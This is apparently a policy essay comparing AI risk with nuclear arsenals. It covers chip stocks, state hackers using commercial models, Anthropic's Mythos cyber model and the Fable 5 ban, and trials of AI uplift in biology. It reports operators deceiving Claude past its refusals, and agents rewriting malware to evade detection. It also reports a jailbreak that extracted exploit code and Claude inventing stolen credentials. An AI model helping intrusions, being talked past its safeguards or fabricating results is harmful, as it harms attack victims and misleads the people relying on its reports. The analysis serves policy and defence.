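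Russia must have more than that, since these sales cover only one supplier and five months. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, had about 3,800 older Nvidia chips in three supercomputers by the end of 2021. But even if Russia had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, the United States and China together would have about 175 times as much computing power, almost exactly the ratio of the nuclear superpowers' warheads to North Korea's. Iran and North Korea presumably have far less computing power than Russia.

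Nobody outside Russia can check such figures properly. According to KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, Russia has stopped publishing its customs data through official channels, and the unofficial records have been incomplete since 2023. Researchers therefore depend on what Russia's trading partners report. A few racks of smuggled servers are also harder to identify than an enrichment plant, because they look like any other servers.

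Russian developers have trained some models from scratch and built others on foreign models. In November 2025, the state-controlled bank Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra, a 702-billion-parameter model that it says it trained from scratch. Its competitor T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of an earlier Qwen model.

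The better-documented Iranian models are adaptations of foreign ones. Researchers at the University of Tehran made PersianMind by training Meta's Llama 2 further on about 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) of Persian text. Meta trained the original on 2 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many. Dorna, from the Iranian company Part, is a version of Llama 3. North Korea isn't known to have released any large model.

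An adapted model gets nearly all of its ability from the weights it started with, so a "national" model is weak evidence of a country's own strength. GigaChat 3 Ultra does suggest that Russia has engineers who can train a large model. But a Russian agency that wants the strongest model it can run on its own chips would probably do better to download a Chinese one.

### Inference compute as an arsenal

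Even a single copy of Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, because its compressed weights take up 1.4 terabytes and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. In practice it takes somewhat more, since the model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

Suppose one copy of a model runs on three servers, or 24 chips. A state with 2,000 such chips could run 83 copies, and a state with 200,000 could run 8,333. A state with a hundredth of the chips can run about a hundredth of the copies, however many chips each copy uses. In this respect inference compute does resemble a stock of warheads, and the leaders have nearly all of it.

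Anthropic illustrates the scale available to a leader. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, not counting the agents its customers run. By Anthropic's own measurement, Claude also led 26% of its AI research and development, meaning it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. A leader can therefore use its computing power to improve its next model as well as to run the present one, whereas a large stock of warheads doesn't help a country design a better warhead.

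The number of chips needed to run 30,000 agents depends on how many agents one copy of the model can serve at once. If one copy can serve 20, which is only a guess, and the model is about as large as Kimi K3, 30,000 agents would need 1,500 copies and 36,000 chips. On the same assumptions, the 8,000 chips that went to Russia through India could support about 6,700 agents. Anthropic would still have over four times as many on one internal platform, but few hacking groups have close to 6,700 people.

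Chips also differ from warheads in being reusable, so a state with 2,000 chips can do in 100 days what a state with 200,000 does in one. That delay is too long for some purposes, such as exploiting a software flaw in the few days before users install a security update, but an intelligence service that wants to read a foreign ministry's mail can usually wait.

### State use of commercial models

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who can use it, because many owners sell access through the cloud. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Several of them make much of their money by renting it out, which no nuclear power has done with its warheads.

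Russia, Iran and North Korea used American companies' models early on, though the first results were modest. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reported that three Russian, nine North Korean and more than ten Iranian government-backed hacking groups had used its Gemini model, mostly for research, translation and help with code. Google found that the model made them more productive but saw no sign of new capabilities. OpenAI concluded much the same in October 2025, after disrupting more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. Microsoft, which looked at propaganda, counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries producing fake content with AI in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024.

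North Korea got something closer to a new capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes how North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies, earning money for the regime. Some of them could neither write basic code nor communicate professionally in English without it. The regime used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could place. North Korea has almost no computing power of its own, but it used Claude to get around this shortage of skilled people.

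Russian hackers made more serious use of the same company's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links an espionage operation, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took mail from at least eight other organisations. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and rewrote it until it escaped detection, while the humans mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

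Midnight Blizzard was breaking into Western governments long before it had such help, so the model made an already capable service faster and cheaper. Microsoft separately described part of the same operation, the theft of data from hotel guests, in July 2026, so the case is better supported than most.

Most propaganda made with Claude reached few people. Anthropic rates reach on a scale from one to six, and it gave a four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic because a local radio station broadcast the operation's material every day. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

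Three operations tied to Iranian state institutions were each rated three. The largest spread its material across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind the accounts hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers.

These reports probably overstate how much trailing states rely on commercial models, because a company can observe only what happens on its own service. If Russian hackers ran Kimi K3 on smuggled chips, nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI would see it. One case involving an open-weight model is publicly known. In 2025 Ukrainian officials and Google described malware that got its commands from a Qwen model hosted by the American company Hugging Face, and they linked the malware to Russian military intelligence. The attackers were Russian, the model was Chinese and the host was American, so a ranking of countries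 by computing power would have been little help in tracing the threat.

### GTG-1002: a campaign attributed to China on an American model

The best-known case of state hacking with AI involves a leading state. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025 and, over the next ten days, investigated, banned accounts and notified the organisations affected. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002.

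The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Claude is supposed to refuse this kind of work, but the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for.

Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, from examining the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data by value. Humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match.

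Claude also sometimes invented login details, and it claimed to have extracted secret information that was in fact public. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security experts doubted parts of this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and it published none of the technical traces that other companies could have used to look for the same attackers. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised that omission. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get the models to do so much when everybody else finds them frustrating. Other critics pointed out that the group had relied on widely available hacking tools and had mostly failed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models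 are powerful and that it watches them closely.

The 80% to 90% figure is the hardest to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it measured work. If humans did only 10% to 20% of the work they would otherwise have done, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets. That is an upper bound, since it assumes the human share already includes the time spent checking for results Claude made up. It would also mean more attempts at the same low success rate, which would be useful to a spy agency but not revolutionary.

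Anthropic reported in 2026 that every type of attacker it investigated had since adopted a similar way of working. This time it published technical traces for many of the cases. That addresses part of the criticism, but not as it applies to GTG-1002.

The doubts concern how much Claude achieved and who was behind the campaign, and they hardly affect the question of ownership. If Anthropic is right about the attribution, a group working for China used an American model even though China has the second-largest stock of AI chips and its own companies publish strong models. A table of national resources would have listed the computing power used in this campaign under the United States. Anthropic could also end the group's access by banning its accounts, a remedy nobody ever had against a foreign warhead, but it did so only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

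### Smuggled, rented and stolen computing power

Most of what is known about chip smuggling concerns China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the computing power in China.

Individual shipments can be tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

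A single server makes little difference to China, but three would be enough to run a copy of Kimi K3 in Pyongyang. Export controls probably limit how many agents a trailing state can run, but they can't stop it from running some.

Renting is simpler than smuggling. Epoch AI explains that current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, subject to limits on use and checks against sanctions lists. Sanctions bar North Korea and much of the Iranian and Russian state from doing this, but a government that can place fake employees in American companies can presumably also rent servers through a front company. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the 24 chips needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $1,700 a day.

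Criminals have found an even cheaper method, which is to steal the access keys that customers use to connect their software to a commercial model. The thief can then use the model at the customer's expense. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign in 2026 entirely on stolen keys. In another case, hackers connected with the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. A state's intelligence service could also use stolen keys.

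Borrowed computing power works best on a small scale. The owner of a stolen key receives the bill, and a cloud company can close a suspicious account, so an operation that needed 30,000 agents for months would be hard to hide, while a few dozen agents would be much less conspicuous. Nobody can switch off smuggled chips from a distance, but they are hard to obtain in large numbers. A trailing state can therefore get a small force of agents by several routes but has no easy way to get a very large one.

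### Which harms need many agents

The leaders' advantage in chips is decisive when a harm takes a great deal of labour. It would take a great many AI agents to search most of the world's important software for flaws before anyone else does, monitor the private messages of an entire population, or automate the research behind the next generation of models. Russia could attempt some of this on a limited scale, but Iran and North Korea could not with the chips they are likely to have.

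Espionage against chosen targets needs far fewer agents. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers in Anthropic's report collected intelligence from public websites with a standing fleet of thirteen. The French-speaking activist with the stolen keys worked alone, tracked 42 targets, including political parties and media companies, and got inside at least 14. After analysing 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how well they organise their agents than for their technical skill. A small intelligence service can learn to organise agents well without owning a large data centre.

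Some attacks also spread on their own. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that went on to disable companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The program copied itself from one victim's machines to the next, so the harm had almost nothing to do with how much computing power the attackers owned. The hackers did this without AI. An AI model would need to be skilled to help someone else write such a program, but the attacker would need to run only a few copies of the model. Harm from biological weapons may depend just as little on how many copies an attacker can run.

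Neither NotPetya nor anything that Russia, Iran or North Korea is known to have done with AI came close to threatening civilisation. The documented cases involve stolen mail, fraudulent wages and propaganda that few people read. They are good evidence that a state can use far more AI than it owns, so a low chip count is no reason to dismiss a state as a source of risk. But they do little to show that any of the three could cause a catastrophe today.

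Anthropic also found no misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, in the cases it published, apart from one attempt at distillation. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. Whether a trailing state can borrow the most dangerous capabilities therefore depends on how well a few private companies guard them.

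## Claude Mythos Preview: a cyber capability owned by a company

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In the nuclear age, a government would have built such a dangerous capability and decided who could use it. This time a private company did both, which makes Mythos Preview a good test of the assumption that states hold the means of catastrophe and keep control of them.

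### Who got the model first

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners that would use the model to secure their own software. They include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that many other companies build on. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access and promised up to $100 million in free use. It expected similar models to reach less careful people before long and wanted the owners of important software to find its flaws first.

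In a few weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws that developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on the software of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic had consulted the American government but set the security requirements for entry itself. A private company was therefore deciding which suppliers of hospitals and power grids would get the best available defence,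 and in what order.

### What British testers measured

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test involving a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which Kimi K3 was later tested on too. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

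In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, finishing the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished that simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

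With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be luck, though the result on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely. As in the Kimi K3 test, nobody was defending the networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Unlike a count of warheads, AISI's estimate of Mythos Preview went out of date in about a month, though no new product had gone on sale. The British testers learned of the change because they received the newer version. Having two versions also confused the public debate. Some people dismissed Mythos Preview as hype because GPT-5.5 equalled the version AISI tested first, but Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's partners had the stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, though the lead could be anywhere from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three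 months ahead.

### The same work for repair and attack

A defender who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it start with the same work, so a model that is good at that work helps both. They read the code, look for a mistake (such as a place where the program writes more data than it has room for) and check whether an outsider could exploit it, before the defender writes a fix or the criminal writes an attack.

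A version of Mythos Preview that could search for flaws but not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them, would lack most of what was new in the model. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit writing but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

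But defenders need exploits as well. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why defenders waste less time on false alarms with Mythos Preview than with earlier models. A developer also can't easily leave the ability to write exploits out of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes it directly to the model's general ability to understand and change complex software, which is what programmers pay for.

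Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that its civilian and military uses are easier to separate than those of AI. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on that distinction. They find no equivalent in AI, where a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

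They slightly overstate how firm the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology. Some countries extract plutonium for civilian fuel, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel, which is why governments have argued about Iran's for so long. But an inspector can measure how far a batch of uranium has been enriched. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. No similar measurement can distinguish someone who wants to repair a software flaw from someone who wants to exploit it. The difference lies in what the person intends to do next, which a company selling access to a model has to guess from the request.

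### Fable 5 and the 18-day ban

On June 9, Anthropic responded by releasing the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Because the classifiers can't determine a user's intentions, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. They still intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Verdict's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards and API access*.

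Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. Its own staff and outside testers, including the American and British governments, attacked the new safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, but Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were ready.

The American government reversed that decision three days later. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

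A jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, triggered the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report made the White House worry about China gaining access, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company.

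The seriousness of the finding is still disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique amounted to asking for routine repair work. It later tested several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government's letter gave no details to compare with it.

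Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people suspected the order was further punishment in a quarrel between Anthropic and the Trump administration that had become public in February. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its product was. Amazon's report is the best-supported cause, though we can't know whether officials would have treated another company as harshly.

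On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the group as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

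### A custodian with customers

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, sees a conflict between control and profit that better classifiers won't solve. American nuclear planners use the word "surety" for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control, so that nobody steals one or fires one by mistake. AI companies, however, earn money by getting their models to as many people as possible.

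She also compares the heads of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She thinks they have a similar personal power over the release of a model. But voters elect presidents and Congress can impeach them, whereas chief executives answer to investors.

Gibbons's contrast between guarding and distributing is too simple for a company that keeps its model weights. Anthropic sells its models' answers, not the models themselves, and could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer in an evening. But a company that sells access to a weapon has to judge every customer, and it makes those judgements under commercial pressure.

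Anthropic's terms for the version with fewer safeguards have loosened quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 / $125 after free credits |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Same |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | A small group of trusted partners | $10 / $50 |
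| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations, plus enterprise customers through a security product | $8 / $40 |

The price fell by 68% in seven months. Direct access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 still requires vetting, but enterprise customers can skip it by using the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that the public version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than its predecessor. Anthropic maintains the safeguards are just as robust.

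None of this proves that money drove the changes. A more accurate classifier would block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such models for defence. It also gave up income when it kept Mythos Preview off the market and paid for its partners' use. But most of the changes since April also bring in more customers, and Anthropic filed in June to sell shares to the public. The clearest tightening, the new classifier at the end of June, came after a government order.

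Competition also gives companies less reason to withhold a capability. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and open models are close behind. A company that withholds a capability longer than its competitors do loses customers without stopping the capability from spreading.

OpenAI reached a similar point in September 2026, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest on its scale. OpenAI designed that scale and rated its own model on it, whereas no nuclear power ever let a contractor decide whether a new device counted as a weapon.

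### What Washington could order

One reply to Gibbons is that companies are subject to their governments, so the state indirectly has custody of a company's model. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. A government can still regulate models it didn't build, and the US government tried to regulate Anthropic in several ways in 2026.

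The Pentagon first demanded to use AI models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to sign without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models in government work. Courts have since found the label unlawful, according to Gibbons. Bove notes that Anthropic later also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

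The US government was much more successful at forbidding Anthropic to do something than at getting it to meet a demand. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order the same evening, but the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted even after a presidential order and a blacklisting. With nuclear weapons, the government has never had to negotiate with a manufacturer over how it may use its own warheads.

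The ban was also crude. It cut off Britain as completely as China, and when the government allowed Mythos 5 back, American organisations got access first. Foreign partners who were using the model to protect power or water systems had to wait for Washington. The order couldn't restrict Kimi K2.7, which in Anthropic's tests had found the same flaws. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that earlier American attempts to control software exports, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, had mostly failed.

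Since the ban, Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models, report significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for tests. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic itself wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent procedure. Such a law would be a firmer basis for intervention than an emergency export order.

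The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February discussion among more than 60 specialists. They thought Washington had limited ability to steer AI research directly, because private companies lead and fund it. The June order showed that officials can stop a release, but it came after the model existed and gave them no say in what Anthropic would train next.

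### Chinese developers and Beijing

Beijing has stronger legal powers over its companies. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and since 2023 developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. Under a 2021 rule, a company that learns of a flaw in its own software or network equipment must report it to the industry ministry within two days. If a Chinese software maker searched its products with a model like Mythos Preview, the state would soon have a list of the flaws, possibly before customers had the fixes.

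Despite these powers, Beijing has let Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish weights for anyone to download. Officials may like having foreigners depend on Chinese models, or they may consider the current ones harmless enough. Either way, once a company publishes its weights, neither it nor the government can control who has them.

### State, company or both

The nuclear assumption of state custody therefore fails here, because neither government holds the most capable models the way it holds its warheads. Both the company and the state can create risk, but through different decisions. The company chooses what to train, how well to guard the weights and whom to serve, while the state can stop a release or let a dangerous one go ahead. A list of risk sources that included only states would leave out most of the decisions that determined who could use Mythos Preview in April.

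Counting companies also changes the estimate of the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer of such a model has a 2% chance per year of letting the weights escape, through theft or a bad decision. If a country has five developers and their failures are independent, the yearly chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. Each additional developer adds another place from which weights can escape, even if the country's total computing power stays the same.

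Since the leading companies are mostly American and Chinese, most of this risk still originates in the two leading states. Only their governments have direct authority over those companies. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and suggest a similar rule for AI. Such a rule would give Washington and Beijing a stronger reason to supervise their developers before a release, while they can still prevent the weights from spreading.

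## Biological weapons: harm that does not grow with the stockpile

A nuclear power needs another warhead for each additional target, so the size of its arsenal is a good guide to the harm it can do. A contagious disease spreads on its own once released. If a few people with a laboratory could start a deadly enough pandemic, they could do harm that took a superpower's arsenal in the nuclear age. The assumption about scale would then fail, and the risk would depend heavily on whether AI helps small groups start such a pandemic.

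### Why a small release can do as much harm as a large one

Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. If an outbreak begins with *N* people and nothing slows it, it produces *N* × *Rⁿ* new cases in the *n*th round of infection. With *R* at 2, an outbreak that begins with one person produces 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. One that begins with 1,000 people is therefore only about ten rounds ahead, or 50 days if a round takes five days.

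The starting number matters even less to the final toll. In the simplest textbook model, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*). *N* does not appear in the equation because it is tiny compared with the population. With *R* at 2, about 80% of people catch the disease whether the outbreak began with one case or a thousand. In practice, staying at home, quarantines and vaccines lower *R*, but their success depends mostly on the disease and the speed of the response, and very little on how much of the pathogen somebody had stored.

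Harm is independent of the size of the stockpile only for diseases that spread between people. Anthrax hardly ever does, and toxins never do, so the harm they cause still grows with the amount released. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, most of whom had been downwind, but the outbreak did not spread further. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back and spread around the world. Many virologists suspect that it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, neither of which requires a stockpile.

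Even a very bad pandemic might not be a global catastrophe, if that means killing a large part of humanity. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an August 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, which considers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Ten times that is 150 million, or just under 2% of humanity. To end civilisation, a pathogen would have to be far deadlier than COVID-19 and keep spreading despite governments' best efforts to stop it, and nobody knows whether anyone could make one.

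### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI can teach an untrained person passable virology comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work on safe tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

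Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the procedures, but none of the differences in success on individual tasks was statistically significant across all participants. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

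In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI being a slight hindrance to it more than doubling the success rate. For the core sequence as a whole, the top of the interval was 2.35, and even that would mean only about 16% of novices finished instead of 7%.

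The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. At the completion rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with exceptional forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

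The trial gave participants a working laboratory and materials, so it couldn't show whether AI helps anyone obtain them. Participants also did the steps as separate tasks and never combined them into a whole project. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, stresses that the trial examined only what novices could do. Studying whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be considerably harder, and he thinks researchers should begin now.

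*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found that their lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't fix, was only part of the explanation. One task began with choices that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, so much of what looked like clumsiness was bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

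The 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone else, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis weakens the trial as evidence about today's models. Each generation of models gives better advice, but a lack of manual skill would be harder for AI to fix.

### Written tests and trained biologists

AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. But as the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out, accuracy rose from roughly 5% to 17%, so even novices with AI got most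 answers wrong. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

Trials of planning have similar results. People with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a frontier model, according to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). Experts seem to benefit too. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists with doctoral-level training, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Anthropic considered none of the plans fully viable.

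| Who took part | Kind of work | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 novices (Hong and colleagues) | Laboratory | 5.2% finished the core sequence | 6.6% |
| Novices (Zhang) | Problems on a computer | About 17% correct | About 5% |
| 33 trained biologists (Anthropic) | Written plans | Score of 0.64 | 0.37 |

There is no comparable published trial of trained biologists in a laboratory. This is a serious gap, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and so may get more out of the same model. The closest experiment, by OpenAI with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, tested how GPT-5 proposed ideas for laboratory work and revised them after seeing the results.

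The developers have been more cautious than the laboratory trial alone would justify. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. It first gave this rating to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could give such help. It treated GPT-5 the same way the following month.

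Anthropic distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a non-novel weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards to its strongest models since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people with basic training the kind of help described in CB-1. In its June 2026 system card (the published account of a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

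Anthropic was rating its own product, but its judgement on Mythos 5 is at least consistent with the trial, which included no well-resourced experts.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the reasons for doubt

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its programme the most extensive uncovered outside a state. The cult had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees. In 1990 it sprayed what it believed was a deadly toxin near American bases and Japan's parliament. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. When the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood in 1993, some pets and birds died but no people were hurt.

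The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says the cult did better with chemistry because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes hands-on skill. Scientists call such skill tacit knowledge because people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down.

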